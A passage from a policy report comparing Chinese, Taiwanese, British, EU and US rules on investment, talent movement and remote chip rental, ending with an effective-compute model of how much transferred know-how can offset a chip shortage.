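Vetting also does little to stop know-how from leaving with employees who lawfully change jobs. OpenAI could have vetted Yao Shunyu thoroughly and found nothing wrong, and he could still have left for Tencent with everything he remembered about training models.

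## Screening and talent rules in China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the European Union

US rules apply mainly when a foreign investor buys into an American business or when somebody shares technology on a control list. Other governments use different tests. Chinese officials look at where a company's technology and people came from, and Taiwanese prosecutors look at who is behind a research office. British ministers can intervene when someone gains the right to use a sensitive asset. In the European Union (EU), national governments make the decisions, but a new regulation sets the minimum each must screen.

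### China's claim on companies that move abroad

China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus under its Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. The measures cover purchases of shares or assets and indirect investments. They also cover new operations such as a research centre, which the CFIUS rules do not. Zhou explains that a foreign investor must file before making a military-related investment, or before gaining control of a business in an important field such as key technologies or internet services. Control includes the power to materially influence a company's decisions about personnel or technology. An investor with a small stake but substantial influence over a startup's research might therefore have to file.

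A full review can take 105 working days, or about five months, and officials can extend it. China does not publish annual figures as CFIUS does. MLex's *China's block of Meta-Manus deal underscores higher bar for cross-border tech deals* (2026) describes the Manus order as apparently the first of its kind that China has disclosed, so earlier cases may have ended without public disclosure.

Officials had also considered using technology export controls and data rules against the Manus deal. According to O'Melveny, neither would have let them reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have, but the regulator would have had to have evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasoning.

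Export controls are more useful for restricting licences. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with government permission. The rules cover sales, licences, technical services and know-how that a company contributes to a foreign business. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations, China added to the catalogue several speech technologies and the technology for recommending content based on users' data. ByteDance then needed Beijing's consent to hand over the algorithm that selects TikTok's videos. When the two governments outlined a deal in September 2025, a Chinese official said it would include a licence for the algorithm.

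Zhou warns that, for some technologies, Chinese regulators may also require approval before AI source code, training methods and related know-how leave the country. China's rules may therefore cover more AI know-how than American rules do, but companies have to guess how officials will interpret the export-control catalogue.

On 1 June 2026, five weeks after the Manus order, China's State Council issued new rules on investment abroad, which took effect a month later. China had previously regulated such investment mainly through ministry-level rules (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The new rules keep the existing approvals and filings but link them to the controls on technology and data, according to Pillsbury. They also create a security review for investments abroad and let officials fine investors, force them to sell or restrict their future investments. The review covers transfers of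 assets too, according to an AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *China Arms Itself With New Legal Tools to Scrutinize Overseas Investment* (2026).

Conventus Law concludes that China increasingly sees outbound investment as a possible channel for "sensitive technology, data, expertise and talent". The US Treasury gives a similar reason for its own rules on outbound investment.

Since 15 September 2026, China's border rules have also allowed the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at illegal activity and not at ordinary travellers, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

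The reported practice goes further and restricts people not accused of breaking any rule. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that officials had limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. By September the restrictions covered well-known startup founders and executives of strategically important companies. Some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot tell how many people the limits affect.

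These travel limits restrict hiring more directly than any American rule. A US developer can offer a DeepSeek engineer a job, but the engineer may be unable to leave China to take it. The limits also harm China, because researchers who cannot attend conferences abroad learn less from foreign colleagues.

Together, the rules give Chinese officials several chances to intervene in a company based abroad. If a founder in Beijing moves a startup to Singapore and later sells it to an American buyer, officials could object when the founder or a Chinese investor sets up the foreign company, when engineers send it their code, when the founder wants to travel, or when the buyer takes over. The Manus case suggests they can let the early steps pass and still block the sale.

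The rules do little to restrict people who leave early in their careers. A student who goes to Stanford at 22 has no company for regulators to review and probably no controlled technology to export.

### Taiwan's permits for Chinese research offices

Taiwan regulates foreign research offices more directly than the other governments do. Its Cross-Strait Act, which governs relations with mainland China, requires mainland companies in any industry to get approval before operating in Taiwan. Taiwan bans Chinese investment in chip design outright, as Lee noted for Reuters in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* reports that many companies cannot get approval, especially since relations with China have worsened.

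According to Taipei Times (2022), a Chinese company can legally hire a Taiwanese engineer but breaks the law if it runs an unapproved office to recruit engineers and use their work. Many companies therefore hide who owns the office. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) describes how the networking company Gongjin Electronics applied openly and was refused over alleged military ties. Prosecutors say it came back through a foreign investment structure with a Japanese representative, but the money still came from China. Investigators say SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, set itself up as a Samoan company.

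One case involved an AI chip. In 2020 an engineer in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, joined Blue Ocean Smart System, which he believed was American. It paid him $120,000 a year, about double the industry average. He never spoke to an American colleague, and for more than a year he handed over his code and designs at weekly meetings to people who were all in Nanjing. Investigators raided the company in August 2021, alleging that it was a front for a Nanjing company of the same name, and the office closed.

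The Diplomat (2024) describes another arrangement, in which a company spun off from the Chinese chip designer Bitmain combined Chinese money with technology from Taiwanese engineers. Chinese local governments used the resulting AI tools in surveillance systems. Taiwanese law prohibited this kind of partnership, but no comparable law would have stopped it in California unless export controls covered the technology.

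The best figures on enforcement come from the news outlet Rest of World's *Taiwan’s six-year hunt for China’s undercover chip labs* (2026), which Edwards summarises. In six years, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau completed 166 investigations into technology companies that had allegedly hidden their Chinese ties. That is about 28 a year, in line with the "around 25 to 30" that an investigator gave in Taipei Times (2025). Rest of World found court records for 36 of the cases, all of which ended in convictions, and 33 of the 36 involved research or chip design. The outcomes of the other 130 are not in those records. Courts may still be hearing some of them, and prosecutors have probably dropped others.

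The permit rule helps a government worried about tacit knowledge because cases under it are much easier to prove than theft. Prosecutors in Hsinchu bring charges in about 70% of illegal Chinese operation cases but only about 20% of trade secret cases. To prove an illegal operation, they need to show that a Chinese company ran the office without approval, but they don't have to show that a particular engineer gave away a particular secret.

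In 2019 Taiwan also raised the maximum fine for unauthorised mainland investment from NT$600,000 to NT$25 million. Winston & Strawn's *Taiwan’s MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* (2022) describes amendments that banned Chinese companies from using third-country fronts to run unapproved offices. The amendments also introduced prison sentences of up to 12 years and fines of up to NT$100 million (about $3.1 million) for stealing or illegally transferring designated critical technologies. People who work on such technologies with government funding now need approval to travel to China, a narrower restriction than the limits China has reportedly placed on its own AI staff.

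It is harder to tell whether the law deters anyone. Raids apparently peaked in 2021, when the bureau searched 100 companies, but the later fall could mean fewer illegal offices or less police effort. Chinese companies evidently still take the risk. In March 2026 the bureau said it was investigating 11 of them, and in August another 17, after searching 64 sites (The Next Web, *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent*). In October prosecutors charged a man with running an unregistered office in Taipei for a Chinese chip company and sought 18 months in prison (Focus Taiwan, *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm*, 2026).

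Chinese employers attract Taiwanese engineers partly through high pay. A director of a Taiwanese chip company told Rest of World that they often offered five times the local salary, and later as much as ten times. Some recruiting offices run for years. Prosecutors say that one linked to the phone maker OnePlus had run since 2014 and recruited more than 70 engineers. A court document revealed an arrest warrant for the company's founder, Pete Lau, only in November 2025.

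Some signs suggest that engineers have become more careful. The former Blue Ocean engineer turned down a later offer from a small company he could find little about, then checked the ownership of the American company he did join. Hui He, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks poaching has slowed over the past three to five years. She attributes this partly to tighter rules in Taiwan and the United States and partly to China's growing supply of its own chip engineers. If that supply mattered more, poaching would have slowed even without the tighter rules.

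Hui He also objects to treating ordinary recruitment as infiltration, because Taiwanese and Western chip companies hire staff in China. In 2022 a Chinese government spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of intimidating mainland companies. A Taipei lawyer who has represented people called in for questioning said some had trouble proving they could not have known who funded their pay.

Other countries would find Taiwan's approach hard to copy for AI. A chip design office employs dozens of engineers in an industry that clusters around one city, and the Investigation Bureau assigned all 2,000 of its investigators to the campaign in 2020. AI work could be harder to detect, because a few researchers could advise a foreign company from home with laptops and rented chips. Taiwan can also treat any unapproved mainland business as illegal, whereas a country that welcomes most Chinese companies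 would first have to decide which offices needed a permit.

### The United Kingdom's power over licences

The UK's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022. It sets no minimum turnover or market share, so the government could now review a purchase like Google's 2014 acquisition of DeepMind. It also applies to British buyers. Anyone who buys more than 25% of a company active in one of 17 sensitive fields must notify the government and wait for clearance. According to White & Case's *UK FDI*, this duty applies only if the target carries out specified activities, and working in a broadly similar industry is not enough.

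AI is one of the 17 fields, but the category covers only AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics and for cyber security. A startup with a general-purpose chatbot might fall outside it. The government can still call in the purchase of such a startup for review, normally up to five years after completion, if it suspects a security risk.

The Act's most unusual feature is that it covers assets, which include land and equipment but also ideas, information and techniques with economic value, such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, or to use it more than before. The government can therefore block a licence even if nobody buys a company or shares in one, which CFIUS cannot do.

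The UK government first blocked a deal under the National Security and Investment Act in July 2022. The University of Manchester had agreed to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensor technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which would have let the Chinese company develop, manufacture and sell products with it. Each pixel in these sensors has its own small processor, so the sensor can pick out a moving object without sending the full image to a separate processor, as an ordinary camera does. The government said the technology could be used to build military or technological capabilities that might threaten national security.

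The order stopped the company from using the university's intellectual property under the licence, including any unpublished designs that came with it. It could not undo the publication of the Manchester researchers' papers about the sensors, and it would not have prevented a Chinese company from offering one of those researchers a job.

If a foreign AI company hired a London startup's engineers and licensed its code, the British government could call in the licence for a national security review. The company could then drop the licence and hire only the engineers, but it would risk a lawsuit if they reused the startup's code. The competition authority's finding that Inflection's staff amounted to an enterprise might help the government argue that its power also covers hiring a team, but competition law is separate from the security regime.

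Britain does not require AI researchers to get permission to work abroad. A new foreign research centre needs no approval under the Act unless the company acquires something sensitive to create it. The main British check on people applies when they arrive. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign students and researchers, including Chinese citizens, need clearance before they work on certain subjects with possible military uses.

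The UK government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, of which 1,135 were mandatory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The total was 15% higher than in the previous year and almost four times the number of filings CFIUS considered in 2025. One reason for the difference from CFIUS is that most CFIUS filings are voluntary.

British officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54 for a closer look, along with six that had not been notified (Bristows). Ministers made nine final orders and prohibited one purchase, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). Defence accounted for 58% of notifications, so the total is weak evidence about AI. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Chinese investment received particular scrutiny.

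These figures are also a poor guide to the power over licences, because nobody has to notify the government of an ordinary asset purchase or licence. A university might not realise that a contract is sensitive, and officials would then have to find it themselves.

The UK government began consulting on changes to the sensitive fields in 2025. Goodwin reports that the proposals would narrow the AI category and extend mandatory notification in others, including data centres and advanced materials. The narrower AI category would spare some companies with little sensitive AI the cost of a filing. Ministers could still call in deals outside it, but they would no longer be notified of all of them in advance.

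### The European Union's new minimum

The EU's member states screen foreign investment under their own laws. A 2019 regulation encouraged them to do so and set up a system for sharing information. According to the European Commission, they handled about 1,800 cases in 2023 and blocked roughly 1% of those they formally screened. All 27 have had a screening law since Cyprus introduced one in April 2026, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026).

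The Council of the EU adopted a revised regulation on screening foreign direct investment on 8 June 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments*, 2026). It entered into force in July, and member states have until 17 January 2028 to adapt their laws (Barth, Kemp and Coleman, 2026). Some may move sooner, and Germany has said it will apply the rules early (Mondaq, *Reform of the EU FDI Screening Regulation*).

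The main change is that every member state will have to screen foreign investments in certain fields, including AI, chips, quantum technology and dual-use goods, before they go ahead. Today a startup's protection can depend on which country it is in. From 2028 a Chinese or American company that wants to buy an AI developer covered by the rules will need approval whether the developer is in Portugal or Germany, though the two governments could still reach different decisions.

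The new regulation also covers buyers inside the EU that a foreign investor controls. In a 2023 case about a Hungarian quarry, the EU's top court held that the old regulation generally did not apply to buyers established in the EU, even if their owners were outside it. A Chinese group could therefore sometimes avoid screening by buying through a German subsidiary. Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes* points out that the new definition requires a controlling foreign interest, but member states may also screen companies with a foreign minority owner.

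Each country still decides whether to screen new research centres. The regulation defines greenfield investment but does not require countries to screen it. France could require approval for a new Chinese AI lab in Paris while Ireland let the same company open one in Dublin. Researchers can move freely between the two countries, so the Dublin lab could recruit from Paris.

National authorities must also be able to call in a completed deal for at least 15 months and at most five years after it closes, according to White & Case's *New EU FDI Regulation will come into force in January 2028*. Even the five-year limit may be too short, as a recent Dutch case shows. Wingtech, a Chinese company, took control of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia in 2019. On 30 September 2025, almost six years later, the Dutch government had to use an emergency law from 1952 to give itself power over the company's major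 decisions. It said it feared that important technological knowledge would leave the Netherlands and Europe.

China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which threatened supplies to European carmakers, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes simple chips, not AI processors, but a foreign company could similarly buy an AI developer with approval and then move its know-how abroad years later through ordinary instructions to staff. The new regulation largely exempts restructuring within a company, as Mondaq notes, so investment screening would rarely give governments a second chance to stop such a transfer.

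### Which rules reach which route

The table compares how each government treats foreign companies that want local know-how. For the EU, it describes the minimum rules that will apply from January 2028.

| Government | New research centre | Hiring | Licence without shares | Purchase of a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No CFIUS review | No general limit; sharing listed technology may need a licence | Export controls, if the technology is listed | CFIUS can review it |
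| China | Security review in sensitive fields | Reported travel limits on some AI staff | Approval needed if the technology is in the export catalogue | Security review, which can extend to companies that have moved abroad |
| Taiwan, for mainland companies | Approval needed | Legal in itself; illegal through an unapproved office | Illegal transfer of critical technology is a crime | Approval needed; banned in chip design |
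| United Kingdom | Generally outside the Act | No general limit | The government can call it in | Notification required for some AI companies; the government can call in others |
| European Union | Each member state decides | No general limit | Generally outside investment screening; export controls may apply | Approval needed for AI companies on the common list |

A company can exploit the differences between these rules by changing the country or the route. Beijing Infinite Vision Technology could not license Manchester's sensors, but it could approach a European university with similar technology, where investment screening would probably not apply. The university would need permission only if export controls covered the technology. A Chinese company that cannot open a chip design office in Hsinchu can try to open one in London or California and offer Taiwanese engineers jobs there.

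The deemed-export rule also has no general counterpart in Britain or the EU. An engineer in Cambridge, England, can usually explain a listed chip design to a Chinese colleague in the same office if the technology isn't subject to American rules and nobody suspects it will be used for something like nuclear weapons. The colleague would need to comply with export controls before taking the design to China, but officials would struggle to detect what the colleague had memorised.

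Investment in China is another gap in the rules. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in AI, chips and quantum technology, but it did not ask them to ban any. Britain has no general ban on such investments either.

Allied governments could close some of these gaps fairly easily by copying Britain's power over licences or by telling each other about deals they have refused. Neither step would restrict hiring, so a Chinese company that cannot buy a London startup or license its code could still offer jobs to the startup's engineers. Of the five governments in the table, only China is reported to stop private-sector AI researchers from travelling when nobody has accused them of wrongdoing.

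## Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

Chinese researchers who are barred from leaving the country can still log in to computers in Malaysia. Until November 2026, this kind of remote access gave Chinese AI companies a lawful way to use chips they could not import. Their foreign offices helped arrange the access, so the offices that move know-how across borders could also provide the compute needed to apply it.

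### How a company used chips it could not buy

In a typical arrangement, a data-centre company in Southeast Asia buys Nvidia chips and sells time on them. A Chinese developer uploads its code and data, trains a model remotely and downloads the weights. The chips never enter China. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that US controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models.

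BIS's advisory opinions had long held that the export rules did not cover renting computing power or using software remotely, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use even an H100 abroad if a compliant third party owned and managed it, as Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* explains.

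The first US export controls on advanced chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could receive chips that its parent could not. In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was located. Some exporters later doubted that the licence requirement still applied, because the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it did, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

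A subsidiary in Singapore could still rent chips, because it looked like a local customer. It could sign the contract, pay the bills and employ engineers to prepare the machines. The Wall Street Journal described one such case in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending that much training data over the internet would have been slow and conspicuous. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia. It first signed for them through a subsidiary in Singapore, then set up a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

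### How much compute Chinese companies rented

Renting grew after April 2025, when the United States tightened restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies that trained language models in Southeast Asia, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, which cites the Financial Times. Chinese companies also supplied some of the buildings, and by August 2026 Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Caixin, 2026, *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia*). That month BIS was reviewing how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

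The best recent estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Its October 2026 figures measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) summarises the figures in Russian.

| | 2026 | Forecast for end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented through foreign clouds | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
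| All compute available to China | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented share | 22% | 32% |

Rented chips would thus provide about 43% of the growth between the two dates. The forecast predates the November rule, so it indicates what Chinese companies might lose if the rule works.

These numbers could be far off. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to add up China's supply of chips. It stresses that such estimates vary widely and argues that the US government needs to see more of what cloud companies do. A second ChinaTalk analysis worked backwards from what Chinese companies seem to need. Both put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, well below the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but the second analysis's author admits to a lot of guessing and says both totals could be wrong by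 similar amounts.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates the supply of chips to data centres, not the act of logging in. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot safely ignore obvious signs. BIS will decide applications case by case.

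The requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers. Suppose an operator in Japan buys chips to serve Japanese hospitals and two years later rents most of them to Alibaba. The operator would then need a licence, and so would a new owner who had no part in the original purchase. Putting the chips into a server made outside the United States doesn't avoid the requirement, because the rule has no exemption for products with a small share of American content, as Morrison Foerster explain.

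Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests the government's main leverage over operators is their need for more chips. An operator that has all the chips it wants has less to fear, though it may still need Nvidia for spare parts and the next generation of chips.

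A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the risk of chips being diverted is higher than normal in these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States, such as Amazon and Microsoft, are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption covers only the country licences, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs permission to receive chips that it knows will provide a large amount of compute to ByteDance.

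The new requirement appears not to cover chips inside the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company in Virginia, nothing is exported, so the sale does not need a licence even if a Chinese customer rents the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap if it became law.

### How many chips it takes to reach the threshold

The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Perkins Coie's account of the AI Diffusion Rule equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also works out to about 15,800 per chip.

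The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 each, or around 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 each. If each of the 300 Malaysian servers in the Wall Street Journal's report held eight H100s, the usual number, their combined TPP would have been about 38 million, roughly three times the threshold.

A developer can still do useful work below the limit. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 760 H100s could do the calculations used to train DeepSeek's V3 model in about four months. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the old threshold for controlling model weights, would take them more than ten years.

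A company could try to get around the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of many data centres. But the rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a single system. This matters most for training, where the sites would probably have to be linked because chips working on one large model constantly exchange results. Answering users' questions is easier to divide, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model. Even so, a Chinese company would struggle to replace its present rentals this way, because spreading a million H100-equivalents among unlinked sites below the limit would take more than 1,300 data centres.

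Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. They also expect the threshold and the method for adding up sites to be among the main subjects of public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

### What a headquarters test can and cannot follow

A location test depends on where the chip is, so a company can satisfy it by opening an office in the right country or renting from someone who already has one. A headquarters test depends on who the customer is, so the result doesn't change when ByteDance opens an office in Singapore or registers a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The table shows how the data-centre rule applies to a Japanese operator that buys 1,000 H100s for each of six customers.

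| Customer | Does the operator's supplier need a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance staff in Beijing | Yes | The company's headquarters are in China |
| ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes | Its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China |
| The same subsidiary, only to recommend TikTok videos | No | Commercial recommendation systems are exempt |
| A Japanese reseller that rents the chips to ByteDance | Yes, if the supplier knows | The rule covers indirect access |
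| A startup from Beijing that has moved its headquarters and parent company to Singapore | Probably not | Neither is in a listed country |
| Google's Singapore office, where a Chinese citizen uses the chips | No | The test ignores the nationality of staff |

BIS exempted recommendation systems because it does not think they pose the same security threat. The exemption spares online shops and social networks, but it may be hard to police. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos and develops language models, and it can use the same chips for both. An operator can see how much power a customer draws, but may not be able to tell what the customer's program is for.

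The licence requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so a small company could escape it by redomiciling, as long as the move is real. A startup with 50 engineers might plausibly become Singaporean, as Manus tried to do, but Alibaba could not. BIS tells data centres and chip exporters to look into any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers, so a Singaporean startup run by Chinese founders could raise suspicion without needing a licence. The Treasury's proposed outbound investment rules are stricter on this point, because they take into account who can direct a company's management. Beijing might also object to the move.

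A partner that is only nominally independent is harder to deal with. The words "direct or indirect" cover a company that passes its computer time on to Alibaba, but a supplier has to discover the arrangement first. The partner could also train a model itself, following a Chinese company's instructions, and send over only the weights. This might still break the rule, which covers compute provided "for" a Chinese company as well as to one. But sending the weights would not usually need a separate licence, because the same rule removed the control on them.

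Much of this concern comes from the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. Companies like it are the rule's main target, according to Garekar (2026) in the Straits Times article *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed. The newspaper has also reported an alleged link between Alibaba and the financing of Megaspeed's servers. If a Chinese company paid for a Singaporean company's chips and then rented them, a headquarters test would cover the rental but would not show who really controlled the chips.

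### Reactions, and doubts about enforcement

According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), Reuters reported on 12 November that some Chinese companies, expecting tighter rules, were contacting data-centre operators to reserve capacity abroad, and that one major cloud provider had discussed doing so. The report relied on three unnamed people, who said the companies feared the political effect of a scandal at Nvidia.

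A contract signed in that rush would give limited protection. The 90-day period covers services that a data centre was already providing before 19 November, so a reservation for chips that had not yet arrived would probably not qualify.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)). Singapore's government said it was studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring with US authorities how Singaporean companies could get "trusted access" to chips. It also said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. Garekar writes that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom and leave Singapore with two classes of operator, because local companies need licences that American ones do not.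 American cloud companies could take over some of the lost business, but they may not want sites that operators planned around Chinese demand.

Data-centre companies also worry about their past deals. Wiley says that before November the export rules did not bar them from renting chips to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of such deals. In applying for a licence, an operator that relied on BIS's old opinions might therefore disclose conduct that officials now consider illegal.

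The Institute for Progress had called for tighter limits in October, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington think tank, had proposed stronger checks on the identity and ownership of cloud customers. The rule partly adopts that proposal by requiring due diligence, but it leaves the checks to companies that earn money from the customers they check. Banks have a similar conflict of interest when they look for money laundering, and governments address it with inspections and large fines. BIS would find it harder to use those measures on a data centre in Johor than on one in Ohio.

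It is also unclear how closely BIS will interpret a rule it did not write. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan they had never seen that before. BIS staff will still have to judge the applications and decide what counts as a linked data centre.

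Enforcement abroad depends on foreign governments, and under the rule, those that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. But foreign governments also need cooperation from the United States. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help Singapore's own chip investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, an American server company with an office in Singapore.

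## How far know-how can make up for a shortage of chips

A developer can train a better model by using more chips or by getting more out of each one, so better methods can make up for some of a chip shortage. A simple calculation roughly estimates how much, and how far a company could catch up by hiring a rival's researchers.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine chips and methods in a quantity called effective compute:

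E = C × A

C is physical compute, the number of operations that a developer's chips, owned or rented, perform to train a model. A is the efficiency of the developer's methods, measured against a fixed starting point. If a new method produces an equally good model with half the operations, A doubles. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, counts better training data as part of A, because cleaner data also reduces the compute a developer needs.

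Suppose the leader's effective compute grows g-fold a year and a follower's is smaller by a factor of r. If both grow at the same rate, the follower trails by

12 × ln r / ln g months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The factor r is the gap in chips multiplied by the gap in methods. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the delay splits into one part for chips and another for methods.

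Suppose the leader's C grows fourfold a year and its A threefold, so that g is 12. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) arrives at a similar figure, about 11, by multiplying yearly growth factors of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better methods.

A hypothetical chip-poor developer has a tenth of the leader's chips and uses methods that are 8 months old. The chip shortage sets it back about 11 months and the older methods about 3.5. A hypothetical isolated developer has a third of the leader's chips, but its methods are 18 months old. The chip shortage sets it back about 5 months and the older methods about 8.

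The two developers trail the leader by similar amounts, roughly 15 and 13 months. But if both learned everything the leader knows, the chip-poor developer would still trail by 11 months and the isolated one by 5.

### What newer estimates change

Other estimates broadly support the fourfold growth in chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a November 2026 update, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth at about fivefold for the models that use the most training compute.

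The growth in A is much less certain. The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar rate for running open models, with better methods cutting costs 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for training is now tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows the delay in months at each rate, with the growth in chips kept at fourfold.

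| Yearly growth in A | Chip-poor: delay from chips | Chip-poor: delay from methods | Isolated: delay from chips | Isolated: delay from methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 13.3 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 3-fold | 11.1 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 10-fold | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| 50-fold | 5.2 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 13.3 |

The total delay stays between about 11 and 16 months in every case, but the share that know-how can remove varies widely. At the threefold rate, a full transfer of methods removes about a quarter of the chip-poor developer's delay. At the tenfold rate it removes 40%, and for the isolated developer about three quarters.

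The delay caused by having fewer chips is shorter in the lower rows because the leader passes through each level faster. The chip-poor developer still has a tenth of the leader's chips, so it is no closer to the leader in what it can build at any given time.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a still higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match a level of capability that already exists, which is what a follower has to do. Part of that reduction may come from training small models on the outputs of large ones, which a follower can do only while there is a leader to copy.

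All these rates could also be too high. Most studies assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, and Epoch AI reports a criticism that this assumption could exaggerate growth as much as ninefold. Developers also train models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure progress.

### Methods that need many chips

The formula treats a method as equally useful to everyone. Ho and colleagues found little sign that the benefit changed with the amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments and reached a different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

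In one study, researchers took a small transformer, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same quality. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. The researchers then compared transformers of several sizes with the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

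Extending these trends to the compute developers used in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale. For a developer still working with very little compute, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold.

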